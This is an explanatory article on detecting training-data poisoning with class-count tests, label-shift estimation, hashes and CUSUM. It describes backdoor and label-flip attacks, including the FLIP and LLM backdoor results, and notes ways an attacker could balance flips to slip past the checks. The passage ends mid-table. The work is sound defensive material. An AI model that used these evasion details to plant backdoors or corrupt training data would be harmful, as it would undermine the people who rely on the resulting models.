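# Detecting training-data poisoning from label distributions, class balance shifts and dataset modification records

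## How training data are tampered with and what traces this leaves

Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves. A supervised model learns from samples, such as photographs or emails, each with a label that names its class ("cat", "spam"). Training adjusts the model until its answers agree with the labels, and treats planted samples and wrong labels the same as the rest of the data. Anyone who can alter the data therefore has some influence over the model without touching the model itself.

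*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by their goal. An untargeted attack lowers overall accuracy, while a targeted attack makes the model misclassify particular inputs, such as one person's loan application. A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a small yellow square in the corner of a photograph. According to the survey, a deep network can memorise poisoned samples with little loss of performance on clean inputs, so a good test score is weak evidence that the training data were clean. However, people can inspect the data files and tables before training starts.

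### Four operations on a dataset

An attacker can tamper with a dataset of n samples, each labeled with one of K classes, by flipping labels, injecting new samples, altering the content of existing samples, or deleting them. Flipping a label means changing it to a wrong one without altering the sample. When injecting a sample, the attacker also chooses its label.

The poison rate is m/n, where m is the number of samples the attacker flipped, altered or injected, and n is the number of samples in the dataset after the attack. Injecting two samples into a set of twelve therefore gives a rate of 2/14, or 14.3%. Deletion leaves no poisoned samples, so its poison rate is zero however many samples the attacker removes, and the number of missing samples has to be stated separately.

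*A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) uses a similar list of changes (insertion, deletion, modification, and their combinations). It omits the case where an attacker deletes some samples and inserts equally many, because the effect is the same as modifying that number of samples. For the same reason, someone comparing two copies of a dataset cannot tell an altered photograph from a deleted one replaced by another, unless each sample has a stable identifier.

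Altering content is the least obvious of these operations, because the label can stay correct throughout. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe one way to do it. Suppose the attacker wants the model to call a certain dog photograph $x_t$ a cat. They take an ordinary cat photograph $x_b$ from the training set and search for the image $x$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

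$$\|f(x) - f(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - x_b\|^2$$

Here $f$ is an already trained network that turns an image into a list of numeric features. The first term pulls the new image's features towards the dog's, the second keeps its pixels close to the original cat's, and the constant $\beta$ sets the balance. The result still looks like a cat and is still labelled "cat", but its features are close to the dog's, so a model trained on enough such images tends to classify the dog as a cat too. Such a sample is called a clean-label poison because its label looks correct and the attacker altered or chose only the content.

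An attacker can manipulate a model just by deleting training data. In *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks*, Barash, Farchi and colleagues (2021) removed training samples to make models misclassify a single chosen test sample. The remaining samples were all genuine and kept their original labels. When the attacker knew the model, removing a small number of samples succeeded more than 80% of the time.

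### Who can perform them

An annotator can flip labels, but only on the items in their own queue. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes such workers, who label given images from a fixed list of classes. It distinguishes the share of the data that the attacker can relabel from the share of that portion that the attacker flips. For example, an attacker can flip 5% of a dataset by flipping half of the labels in one tenth of it or one tenth of the labels in half of it. In the paper's experiments, wide access with sparse flipping often did more damage than narrow access with dense flipping for the same total number of flips. Wide access gives the attacker more labels to choose from, and sparse flipping presumably makes any single batch look less suspicious.

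A data supplier controls the whole delivery, so they can plant samples, flip labels, alter content or withhold samples, and the customer has no earlier copy to compare it with. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attack on SpamBayes, an email filter that learns from messages labelled as spam or legitimate. The attacker sends spam full of words that are common in legitimate mail. These messages enter the training set correctly labelled as spam, and the filter starts to treat legitimate mail as junk.

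The owner of a web page can poison a dataset by putting content on the page and waiting for a scraper, a program that collects data from the web, to pick it up. Some datasets are lists of links, and for these the owner can also swap or remove an image after the curators have listed its address. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M this way at about $60. LAION-400M lists about 400 million captioned images, so 0.01% is around 40,000 images.

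Normally, only an intruder who has broken into the storage or an insider with write access can perform all four operations on data that the defender already holds. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) point out in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that an attacker who has not breached the defender's database can normally only inject data, so they treat injection as the more realistic threat. Someone with write access may also be able to edit the logs, which outsiders cannot do.

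### What each operation leaves behind

The example dataset has twelve photographs (n = 12) in two classes (K = 2). Samples 1 to 6 show cats and are labelled "cat"; samples 7 to 12 show dogs and are labelled "dog". Each photograph is a separate file, another file holds the labels, and the owner has kept an older copy of all the files. The table shows the result of performing each operation on its own.

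| Operation | Cats / dogs by label | Fit between label and content | Comparison with the older copy | Modification records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 / 6 | All 12 fit | Identical | No writes since the copy |
| Flip sample 3 from "cat" to "dog" | 5 / 7 | Sample 3 does not fit | One label differs | New timestamp on the label file; a write in the access log |
| Inject two cat photographs labelled "dog" | 6 / 8 | The two new samples do not fit | Two samples have no counterpart | Two new files; a write to the label file |
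| Alter a few pixels of sample 10 | 6 / 6 | All 12 fit | One image differs | New timestamp on one image; label file untouched |
| Delete samples 1 and 2 | 4 / 6 | All 10 fit | Two samples missing | Deletions in the access log; a write to the label file |

The last four columns show the four kinds of trace, and each calls for its own methods. Each can also fail to reveal an attack. If an attacker flips sample 3 to "dog" and sample 9 to "cat", the counts return to 6 and 6. If they inject two real dog photographs with invisible changes, every label fits. Comparing the dataset with an older copy fails if no such copy exists or if the owner made it after the attack. Modification records can mislead too, because a photograph that arrives through the regular scraper produces a normal log entry, and an intruder with enough rights can set a file's timestamp to any value.

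Evading all four checks at once (class counts, label fit, comparison with an older copy, and the modification log) is harder. The pair of balancing flips leaves the counts unchanged but produces two labels that don't fit their samples and two differences from the older copy. The altered dog in the table passes the first two checks, but any exact comparison finds it. Clean-label samples that arrive by the normal route are the hardest for the defender to detect, because their labels fit, the log is in order, and the older copy has no earlier version to compare them with. The defender can still test their content against a reference sample, meaning data believed to be clean.

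### Hashes, and the vocabulary of tests

A full second copy of a large dataset takes up a lot of space, so people often keep hashes instead. A cryptographic hash function computes a short string of fixed length from a file of any size. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one pixel or letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If today's hash of sample 10 matches last year's, the file is almost certainly the same. If the hashes differ, the file has changed, but you can't tell from them where or how much. A match doesn't prove that the file was clean last year, so it is important to have a verified snapshot, which is a stored copy of the dataset, or of its hashes, whose contents somebody checked at a known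 time.

A publisher can add a digital signature to a dataset by signing its hash with a secret key. Anyone who downloads the data can then confirm where the hash came from. A May 2025 information sheet by US and allied agencies, available on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), recommends signatures and provenance tracking for AI data. It lists maliciously modified data as one of three main areas of risk, along with the data supply chain and gradual drift in the data.

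Two hashes either match or do not, but class counts and scores of how well labels fit vary by chance even when nobody has tampered with the data. Deciding how much variation is too much therefore requires a statistical test.

The starting point is the null hypothesis, the assumption that there was no tampering, in a form precise enough to calculate with. For the toy set it might read: the photographs come from a source that supplies cats and dogs equally often. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from the expected one as the result actually observed. After the single flip the toy set has 5 cats and 7 dogs. A fair source produces a split at least that uneven, in one direction or the other, 77% of the time, so the p-value is 0.77 and there is no reason for alarm. A split of 2 and 10 has a p-value of 0.039. (This is not a 3.9% chance that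 the data are clean. To get that number one would also need to know how common attacks are.)

Suppose the owner flags tampering whenever the labels split 2 against 10 or more unevenly. The false-alarm rate, which is the probability of flagging tampering when there was none, is 3.9%. Power is the probability of flagging tampering when a stated amount of it has occurred. If an attacker gives each arriving photograph a four-in-five chance of the label "dog", the rule has a power of 56%. A stricter rule that flags only splits of 1 against 11 or worse lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.6%, but also lowers the power to 27%. With a fixed amount of data, the owner can improve one only by worsening the other. More data helps with both. With 1,200 photographs, the owner would be practically certain to detect the same attack at the same false-alarm rate.

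### How much tampering an attack needs

The power of a test depends on the amount of tampering, and attacks vary widely in how much they need. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi lowered a classifier's accuracy, or made its training unstable, by flipping 5% of the labels, and well-chosen flips did more harm than the same number of random ones. Their attacker could see the model at every step of training and choose new flips each time, which someone who edits a stored file once cannot do. At the other end of the range, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of up to 13 billion parameters. FLIP, a method that Zhao and colleagues describe, plants a backdoor by changing only the labels.

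The smallest numbers of label flips needed to change a prediction come from *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025). They trained linear classifiers, which separate two classes by a flat boundary, to tell handwritten 4s from 0s on 1,404 samples. Relabelling two training samples was enough for a linear classifier to misclassify one test image of a 0 as a 4.

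Gupta and colleagues define the robustness of a dataset, for a given test image, as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier agrees with all the training labels and also gives the test image the class that the attacker wants. This equals the smallest number of original training labels that a linear classifier can get wrong while giving the test image that class. Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on large datasets, and they compute bounds instead. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test image with the wanted label, train a classifier on the enlarged set, and count the original labels that this classifier gets wrong.

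Ordinary training may not find a suitable classifier even when one exists. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels they had identified and retrained, the test digits were assigned to the attacker's intended class only 17% of the time on average, although the average number of flips was closer to eleven than two. On a set of 18,000 tweets, the attack worked almost every time, but it required over 4,000 flips, nearly a quarter of the labels. The two-flip case is therefore more favourable to the attacker than is typical. Still, two flips in 1,404 labels is a change of 0.14%, which no test on class counts will detect.

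### Ordinary label errors

Honest people mislabel digits at about the same rate. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspect labels in the test sets of ten well-known datasets, then had five crowd workers check each one. They confirmed errors in 0.15% of the labels in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The estimate for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches, was 10.12%, and the average across the ten test sets was at least 3.3%. These are lower bounds because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm didn't flag.

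The 2021 estimate of a 5.83% label error rate for ImageNet, the best-known set of labelled photographs, now looks much too low. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation images from scratch. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and that 3.8% of the images contained no object from any of the 1,000 classes. The rate depends on who does the relabelling. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) set aside the images on which the new annotators were unsure and got 11.1%, compared with 15.7% using a 2020 relabelling. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten plain classes, Guo gives 0.8%. All of these rates come from validation or test data. Volkov and colleagues make no claim about ImageNet's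 training set, whose images differ somewhat from the validation images.

A wrong label is poor evidence of an attack. Flipping 500 correct labels among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would raise the error rate by one percentage point, but estimates of that rate by two careful groups already differ by more than four points. The pattern of the errors may help a little. Northcutt and colleagues found that natural errors are mostly systematic, with a tiger far more likely to be labeled "cheetah" than "CD player", so random flips across unrelated classes would look unusual. However, an attacker who knows this can flip labels between similar classes instead, such as from tiger to cheetah.

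An honest labeling mistake and a label flipped by an intruder are easier to tell apart by when they were made than by how they look. The mistake normally dates from when the annotator first entered the label, whereas the intruder replaces a label that was correct, and an older copy of the dataset or an access log can show the replacement. Timing doesn't distinguish an honest mistake from a dishonest annotator's false label, since both are there from the start.

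## Testing class counts against an expected balance

The simplest check before training is to count the labels in each class and compare the counts with the expected balance. This requires the label file but not the samples or a trained model. The expected balance must come from somewhere other than the labels under test, such as a collection quota, the published counts of a standard dataset, or an earlier batch from the same source.

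### Pearson's chi-squared test

Karl Pearson published the standard test for this comparison in 1900. Let $p_k$ be the expected share of class $k$ and $O_k$ the number of labels actually found in that class. Among n samples, class $k$ should have about $np_k$ labels. The test adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

$$X^2=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{(O_k-np_k)^2}{np_k}$$

Dividing by the expected count accounts for class size, since a surplus of 30 labels is ordinary in a class of 5,000 but enormous in a class of ten. If nobody tampered with the labels and the samples are independent, $X^2$ approximately follows the chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of K − 1. Any statistics package can convert $X^2$ into a p-value.

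Suppose a source supplies 50% cats, 30% dogs and 20% rabbits, and a delivery of 1,000 photographs has 470 labeled cat, 330 labeled dog and 200 labeled rabbit. The expected counts are 500, 300 and 200, so $X^2 = 30^2/500 + 30^2/300 + 0 = 4.8$. With two degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.09, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. If the counts were 440, 360 and 200 instead, the differences from the expected counts would double, so $X^2$ would quadruple to 19.2 and the p-value would fall to 0.00007.

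Often nobody knows the true shares, but there is an earlier batch to compare with. The two-sample form of the test pools the two batches, A and B, to estimate the shares, and then measures how far each batch lies from the pooled estimate:

$$X^2=\sum_{k}\frac{(A_k-n_A\hat p_k)^2}{n_A\hat p_k}+\sum_{k}\frac{(B_k-n_B\hat p_k)^2}{n_B\hat p_k},\qquad \hat p_k=\frac{A_k+B_k}{n_A+n_B}$$

The degrees of freedom are again K − 1. If the earlier batch had exactly 500 cats, 300 dogs and 200 rabbits, comparing it with the first delivery gives $X^2 = 2.36$ and a p-value of 0.31. The evidence is about half as strong as before because the earlier batch has chance variation of its own. An earlier batch ten times the size of the new one would restore most of the lost strength. The formula assumes that the two batches contain different samples. If B is an edited copy of A, a paired test is far more sensitive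 (see "Comparing a dataset with a verified snapshot").

### Rare classes

The chi-squared distribution only approximates the test statistic's distribution, and the approximation gets worse when some expected counts are small. A common rule of thumb is to rely on it only when every expected count is at least five.

The exact multinomial test avoids the approximation used in Pearson's test. It lists every possible set of class counts and computes the probability of each under the expected shares. The p-value is the total probability of all sets that are no more likely than the observed one. For example, 20 samples from a source with one common class (90%) and two rare ones (5% each) might have counts of 16, 4 and 0. Pearson's test gives $X^2 = 10.2$ and a p-value of 0.006. The exact test, which covers all 231 possible outcomes, gives 0.034, almost six times as much. An owner who investigates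 p-values below 0.01 would investigate these counts after Pearson's test but not after the exact test.

Listing every outcome soon becomes impossible, because 1,000 samples and ten classes give about 3 × 10²¹ of them. The usual substitute is to simulate, say, 100,000 clean datasets with the expected class shares and count how many have an outcome at least as unlikely as the real one.

### Measuring the size of a difference

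A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data. In a dataset with ten classes that should each hold 10% of the samples, an honest collector might slightly favour one class, so that it holds 10.05%. With 50,000 samples, this bias adds an average of 0.14 to $X^2$, which is negligible next to the average of 9 expected without bias. With 50 million samples, the same bias adds an average of 139 and the p-value falls far below one in a trillion, even though there has been no attack.

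For this reason it is worth reporting a measure of size alongside the p-value. The total variation distance between the observed shares $q_k$ and the expected shares $p_k$ is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$TV=\tfrac12\sum_k |q_k-p_k|$$

In the first delivery, the total variation distance between the expected and observed class proportions is 0.03. Multiplying it by the number of examples, n, gives 30, the smallest number of label flips that could turn the expected counts into the observed ones. The real number may be larger, since flips in opposite directions cancel in the counts.

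Credit-risk analysts prefer the population stability index:

$$PSI=\sum_k (q_k-p_k)\ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Practitioners commonly read index values below 0.1 as no material change and values above 0.25 as a large one. For small differences the index is close to $X^2/n$, so it removes the effect of sample size. The thresholds come from checking whether a scoring model has gone out of date, and they are much too lenient for detecting poisoning, as the CIFAR-10 attack below shows.

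Neither measure shows how much change is harmful. In a dataset of 50 million samples, a bias of 0.05 percentage points amounts to 25,000 labels and may be harmless, but as few as 250 well-chosen label flips may do damage.

### How many flips the test detects

Suppose an attacker moves m labels from one class to another in a dataset with K equally common classes. The share of the first class falls by m/n and that of the second rises by m/n. The other classes stay as they were. Tampering adds to $X^2$ an average amount called the noncentrality, which is n times the sum of the squared changes in share, each divided by the expected share. Here two classes change by m/n and each expected share is 1/K, so

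$$\lambda = n\left(\frac{(m/n)^2}{1/K}+\frac{(m/n)^2}{1/K}\right)=\frac{2Km^2}{n}$$

For ten classes, the test at the 5% level raises an alarm when $X^2$ exceeds 16.9. To exceed that value 80% of the time, the noncentrality has to be about 15.65. Solving for m gives

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{15.65\,n}{20}}\approx 0.885\sqrt{n}$$

| Dataset size (ten equal classes) | One-directional flips detected with 80% power | Share of the dataset |
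|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 198 | 0.40% |
| 500,000 | 626 | 0.13% |
| 5 million | 1,978 | 0.040% |
| 50 million | 6,255 | 0.013% |

A larger dataset makes the test more sensitive to a fixed poison rate but less sensitive to a fixed number of flips. If an attacker flips 250 labels from one class to another, the test detects the change more than 90% of the time in a dataset of 50,000 labels, but in one of 50 million it raises an alarm only about 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. This is a problem for the defender because the number of poisoned samples an attack needs does not always grow with the dataset.

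If the classes differ in size, the noncentrality is $(m^2/n)(1/p_a+1/p_b)$, where $p_a$ is the share of the class that loses labels and $p_b$ is the share of the class that gains them. Flips involving a rare class are therefore easier to detect. Moving labels from a 20% class to a 1% class produces about five times the noncentrality of moving the same number between two 10% classes.

When the expected shares come from an earlier batch of the same size, the noncentrality halves, and the smallest number of flips the test can detect rises by a factor of √2, to 280 for a dataset of 50,000.

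### A published attack that the counts reveal

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied backdoors made with FLIP, a method that changes only labels and chooses which ones to flip by an optimisation described in "Testing whether each label fits its sample". The attacker flipped 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10 (3%), and the trained network then assigned 99.7% of the source-class test images carrying the trigger to the attacker's class.

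In the attack meant to make the model take dogs for cats, 1,416 of the flipped images were dogs, and 1,499 of the new labels were "cat". CIFAR-10 has exactly 5,000 training images per class, so the attack leaves about 3,584 dog labels and 6,499 cat labels. Pearson's statistic is then

$$X^2\approx\frac{1416^2+1499^2}{5000}\approx 850$$

against an alarm threshold of 16.9. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation of 67 points to the two classes involved, as cats are 22 standard deviations above the expected count and dogs 21 below it. In a second attack, from truck to deer, 1,297 of the flipped images were trucks and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer". This gives an $X^2$ between about 440 and 660, depending on where the remaining flips landed.

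The population stability index for the dog-to-cat attack is 0.017. This counts as no material change under the credit-risk convention, even though an attack of this size can plant a working backdoor.

CIFAR-10 is an unusually easy case for the defender because the correct counts are public and exact. A single flipped label would give counts of 4,999 and 5,001, so no statistical test is necessary. The value of 850 is more informative for datasets drawn from a source whose classes are equal only on average, where this attack would also be impossible to miss. But the counts show only that cat labels are too common and dog labels too rare, not which 1,500 images were relabeled, so the owner still has to find those images or discard the labels of two whole classes.

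### Attacks that the counts miss

Equal numbers of flips in each direction between two classes leave the class counts unchanged, as in the twelve-photograph example, so they add nothing to $X^2$. The same is true if a hundred cats are relabeled as dogs, a hundred dogs as deer and a hundred deer as cats. Random flips barely change the counts in a balanced dataset, because each class gains about as many labels as it loses. An attacker who only wants to lower accuracy can therefore flip a fifth of the labels without being detected by this test.

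Dey and Islam point out that the FLIP backdoor attack doesn't require the flips to fall in a single pair of classes, but its optimisation happens to put most of them there. The attacker could hide the surplus of cat labels by relabelling about 1,500 real cats, most of them as dogs. That would double the poison rate to 6%, probably reduce accuracy somewhat, and leave twice as many wrong labels for other checks to find.

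The count test also fails when nobody knows what the balance should be. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, considered the test as a defence against their own attack and rejected it for this reason. They trained face-recognition models on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, and the clean data already had far more images of some people than of others, so an unusually large class was not a sign of tampering.

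In one version of the attack, Chen and colleagues injected five images derived from one person's photograph and labelled them with another person's name. In each of ten repetitions, the model identified the first person as the second every time. Accuracy on clean test images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without the attack.

The test would have missed the five images even if the classes had been known to be evenly balanced. Each person would have about 468 images, with a standard deviation of about 22, so five more are well within ordinary variation. A second version of the attack used 57 images of various people with a pair of sunglasses added, again all labelled with one name. That is 2.6 standard deviations above the average, but about five of the 1,283 people would be that far above it by chance. A third version, which blended a faint pattern into 115 images,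 would have stood out at more than five standard deviations. The skew in the actual class sizes was therefore an obstacle to detecting only the larger attacks.

### When batches vary more than chance allows

The test treats every label as an independent draw, but labels in real data are rarely independent. The face images were frames from a collection of 3,425 videos, with an average of at least 175 frames per video. All the frames in a video have the same label, so adding one more video of a person adds many identical labels at once.

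If samples arrive in groups of c with a common label, the variance of each class count and the average value of $X^2$ are both c times what the multinomial model predicts. With ten classes and groups of 20, $X^2$ averages 180 instead of 9 for clean batches, so almost all of them would exceed the alarm threshold of 16.9.

The owner can correct for this with past batches they have reason to trust. They compute $X^2$ for each, take the average, and divide by K − 1. The result estimates how many times larger the real variation is than the model assumes. Dividing a new batch's $X^2$ by this number brings the false-alarm rate back to roughly the intended level, but it also reduces the test's power. If the variation is 20 times what the model assumes, the number of flips needed for detection among 50,000 labels rises from 198 to about 885.

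Class shares may also differ from batch to batch because of the season, the region or the choice of websites. Suppose the share of a class normally varies around 10% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. That is 250 labels in a batch of 50,000, compared with 67 from chance alone, and 250,000 labels in a batch of 50 million, compared with 2,100. The smallest detectable number of flips then grows in proportion to n rather than its square root, so a larger batch no longer makes a smaller share of flips detectable.

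### Telling altered labels from a genuine change

An alarm on the class counts may also reflect label shift, a real change in how common the classes are while the appearance of each class stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces the problem with the example of a hospital that trains a pneumonia detector on X-rays of which 0.1% show pneumonia. In January, the detector suddenly finds pneumonia in 5% of patients, probably because more people are sick.

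The inputs can help distinguish the two cases. Relabelling X-rays does not change the pictures, while an epidemic changes which pictures the dataset contains. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) states that if the appearance of each class is fixed, a change in the inputs implies a change in the class shares. It also states that if the distribution of the inputs is fixed, any deviation implies a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

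Lipton and colleagues developed a method for estimating class shares from the inputs alone. They intended it for new data that nobody has labelled yet, but a defender can use it on labelled data by setting the suspect labels aside:

1. Take a classifier trained on a reference sample, and not on the data under test, from which it would learn the attacker's labels.
2. On other reference samples with trusted labels, measure how often the classifier assigns a member of class j to class i. These rates $C_{ij}$ form its confusion matrix.
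3. Run the classifier on the new inputs and record the share $\mu_i$ that it assigns to each class.
4. Solve the equations $\mu_i=\sum_j C_{ij}q_j$ for the true shares $q_j$. In matrix form, $q=C^{-1}\mu$.
5. Compare the result with the shares of the suspect labels.

Step 4 is necessary because a classifier's mistakes distort the shares. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the classifier is right 90% of the time on each. If the true share of A is q, the classifier assigns to A the 90% of real As that it gets right and the 10% of Bs that it gets wrong:

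$$\mu = 0.9q+0.1(1-q)=0.1+0.8q$$

Suppose the source used to supply equal numbers of both classes, but 60% of the new labels are A. If the classifier assigns 50% of the new samples to A, the true share of A is (0.50 − 0.10)/0.8 = 50%, and somebody has altered the labels. If it assigns 58% to A, the true share is 60%, so the labels match the inputs and the shift is real.

With 1,000 new samples and correct labels, the classifier should assign about 540 of the 600 As and 40 of the 400 Bs to A, for a total of 580. The standard deviation is 9.5, so a total of 500 would be more than eight standard deviations too low. This assumes that the classifier's error rates are known exactly. In practice they come from a reference sample, and its size often limits how few flips the comparison can detect. With 50,000 new samples and exact error rates, the comparison would detect about 235 one-directional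 flips with 80% power. If the error rates come from 5,000 reference samples, the same power requires about 800 flips.

| Label counts | Shares estimated from the inputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Unchanged | Altered labels, or injected samples with wrong labels |
| Changed | Changed to match | Genuine label shift, or injected samples with correct labels |
| Unchanged | Changed | Labels altered to hide a real change, or a change in how the classes look |
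| Unchanged | Unchanged | No tampering, or balanced flips |

The last row shows that estimating the true balance does not help detect balanced flips, because the method compares class totals and balanced flips leave them unchanged.

In *Testing for concept shift online*, Vovk (2020) makes a similar separation for data that arrive one sample at a time. His running measure of the evidence that the data have changed is the product of two parts, one for label shift and one for concept shift (a change in how the labels and inputs are related).

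### What the estimate assumes

Lipton and colleagues make three assumptions. Each class must look the same in the new data as in the reference data. Every class in the new data must also occur in the reference data. Finally, the classifier's confusion matrix must be invertible, which means the classifier can tell the classes apart to some extent.

The estimate's precision depends on the quality of the classifier. Lipton and colleagues' bound on the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, and grows with $1/\sigma_{\min}^2$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, written with joint probabilities. For two equally common classes, $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.5 with a perfect classifier, 0.4 at 90% accuracy, 0.1 at 60% accuracy and zero for a coin toss. Going from 90% to 60% accuracy multiplies the bound by 16. If some classes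 are impossible to separate, Lipton and colleagues suggest merging them or using the classifier's probabilities instead of its single best guess. However, merging hides flips between the merged classes, which may be the ones an attacker would choose.

A defender who only needs to know whether the class shares have changed can skip estimating them and test whether the classifier's predictions have the same distribution on the old and new inputs. Lipton and colleagues tried this on three sets of 20,000 handwritten digits and varied how many fives they removed from two of the sets. When they removed none, the test raised false alarms at the intended rate. When they removed half, it had more power than a leading method that compares the images directly, and a better-trained classifier increased the power further.

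The first assumption is the most likely to fail. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics consider pure label shift too narrow for common tasks, and covers cases where class shares and inputs change together. In *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, Li, Han and Ma (2026) tested their method on driving images, with Singapore as the old source and Boston as the new one. The ranges of answers computed with the true class shares contained the right answer less often than the intended 90% of the time, probably because objects look different in the two cities. A defender could wrongly conclude that somebody had altered the labels when the classifier just makes more mistakes in Boston.

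Lipton and colleagues propose a way to check whether only the class shares have changed. They weight each reference sample by the estimated new share of its class divided by the old share. If only the shares have changed, the weighted samples should resemble the new inputs, and a two-sample test on their features can measure any remaining difference. A large difference means that the appearance of the classes has changed and that the estimated shares are unreliable.

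### Better estimates and honest error bars

Inverting an estimated confusion matrix amplifies its errors, especially when there are many classes. *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) assumes that similar classes, such as cars and buses, have similar shares and error patterns, and combines this assumption with the counts. The method returns a range of plausible values for each class, not just a single number.

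Kimura tested it on 10,000 new images, with 5,000 labelled images for estimating the confusion matrix. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true shares. The error on CIFAR-10 was 0.112 for the original method, 0.052 for a maximum-likelihood method and 0.025 for Kimura's. The errors on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and so only about 50 labelled images per class, were 1.62, 0.71 and 0.22. These figures may be unreliable, because the same table gives another method an error of 2.10, and two sets of shares can't differ by more than 2.

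On the same scale, the dog-to-cat attack on CIFAR-10 changes the label shares by 0.06. The original method's error in this experiment was almost twice that, so it could hide an attack that would be obvious if the true balance were known. Kimura's error was less than half of the change. The comparison is rough because the class shares in the experiment were much more uneven than those in the attack.

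Li and colleagues account for this uncertainty by computing a confidence interval for each entry of the confusion matrix and for each predicted share. They then use linear programming to find every set of class shares compatible with all the intervals. If the class shares in the suspect labels fall outside this region, chance is an unlikely explanation. In the two-class example with 10,000 new samples, 5,000 reference samples and a classifier that assigns half of the new samples to A, the 95% region for the true share of A is about 45% to 55%, so the 60% in the labels falls outside it.

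The guarantee holds for any sample size, but it requires exact label shift and makes the region wide. With 500 reference samples, the region still contains 60%, although a direct calculation with the normal approximation gives a discrepancy of more than five standard deviations. A defender who uses the region will raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

The new inputs may include samples that belong to none of the classes. Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves that maximum-likelihood estimates of the class shares tolerate a small contaminated fraction, with an error that depends on the amount of contamination and not on its form. The proof covers contamination from a fixed source. Lecestre leaves the stronger adversarial case for future work, but that case is more relevant to poisoning because an attacker who has seen the data can choose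 samples to mislead the estimate.

### Injected samples with correct labels

Suppose a balanced two-class dataset holds 10,000 samples and an attacker adds 2,500 real photographs of class A, correctly labelled. Class A now makes up 60% of the labels, and the count test raises an alarm. A classifier with 90% accuracy assigns 58% of the samples to A, and correcting for its errors gives an estimated true share of 60%. The labels therefore match the inputs, as they would after a genuine shift, even though an attacker caused this one.

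In the class counts, the attack on the SpamBayes filter would look like an ordinary increase in spam. If an attacker instead adds samples to every class in proportion to its share, the class balance stays the same, so testing it would not reveal the attack.

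## Tracking label shares over time and by contributor

Label flips that cancel out in a dataset's totals may show up when the owner counts labels separately for each contributor or batch. Suppose two annotators each receive 1,000 emails, of which 200 are spam. One labels 50 spam emails as legitimate and ends up with 150 spam labels. The other labels 50 legitimate emails as spam and ends up with 250. Together they have 400 spam labels out of 2,000, which is the expected 20%, so a chi-squared test on the total would show no deviation. But if emails are assigned to annotators at random, an honest annotator's spam count has a standard deviation of 12.6. Each annotator's count is therefore almost four standard deviations from the expected 200, with a p-value of 0.00008.

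A one-time attack is also harder to detect in totals. If someone adds 50 false spam labels to one of 50 such batches, the spam count is four standard deviations above its expected value for that batch, but only 0.6 above for the year's 50,000 labels.

### Small changes across many batches

Checking each batch separately works badly when an attacker makes a small change to every batch. Suppose batches of 1,000 emails normally contain 20% spam, and an attacker raises the share of spam labels to 21%. The average batch then has 210 spam labels instead of 200. An alarm set three standard deviations above the expected count goes off at 238 or more. Under 2% of the altered batches reach that count, so on average the owner waits almost 60 batches for the first alarm.

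The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection, adds up the small excesses. Let $x_t$ be the number of spam labels in batch t and $\mu$ the expected number. Starting from $S_0=0$, the owner computes

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-\mu-k)$$

and investigates when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is an amount of excess that the rule forgives in every batch. Without it, the sum would wander upwards by chance and eventually cross any threshold. Because the sum never falls below zero, a long quiet period does not build up credit that an attacker could use later.

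The allowance k is usually half the change the owner wants to detect. Here that change is ten labels, so k = 5. According to SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, the threshold h is typically four or five standard deviations; five gives 63 labels. The table shows how the sum might develop when the true share is 21%.

| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
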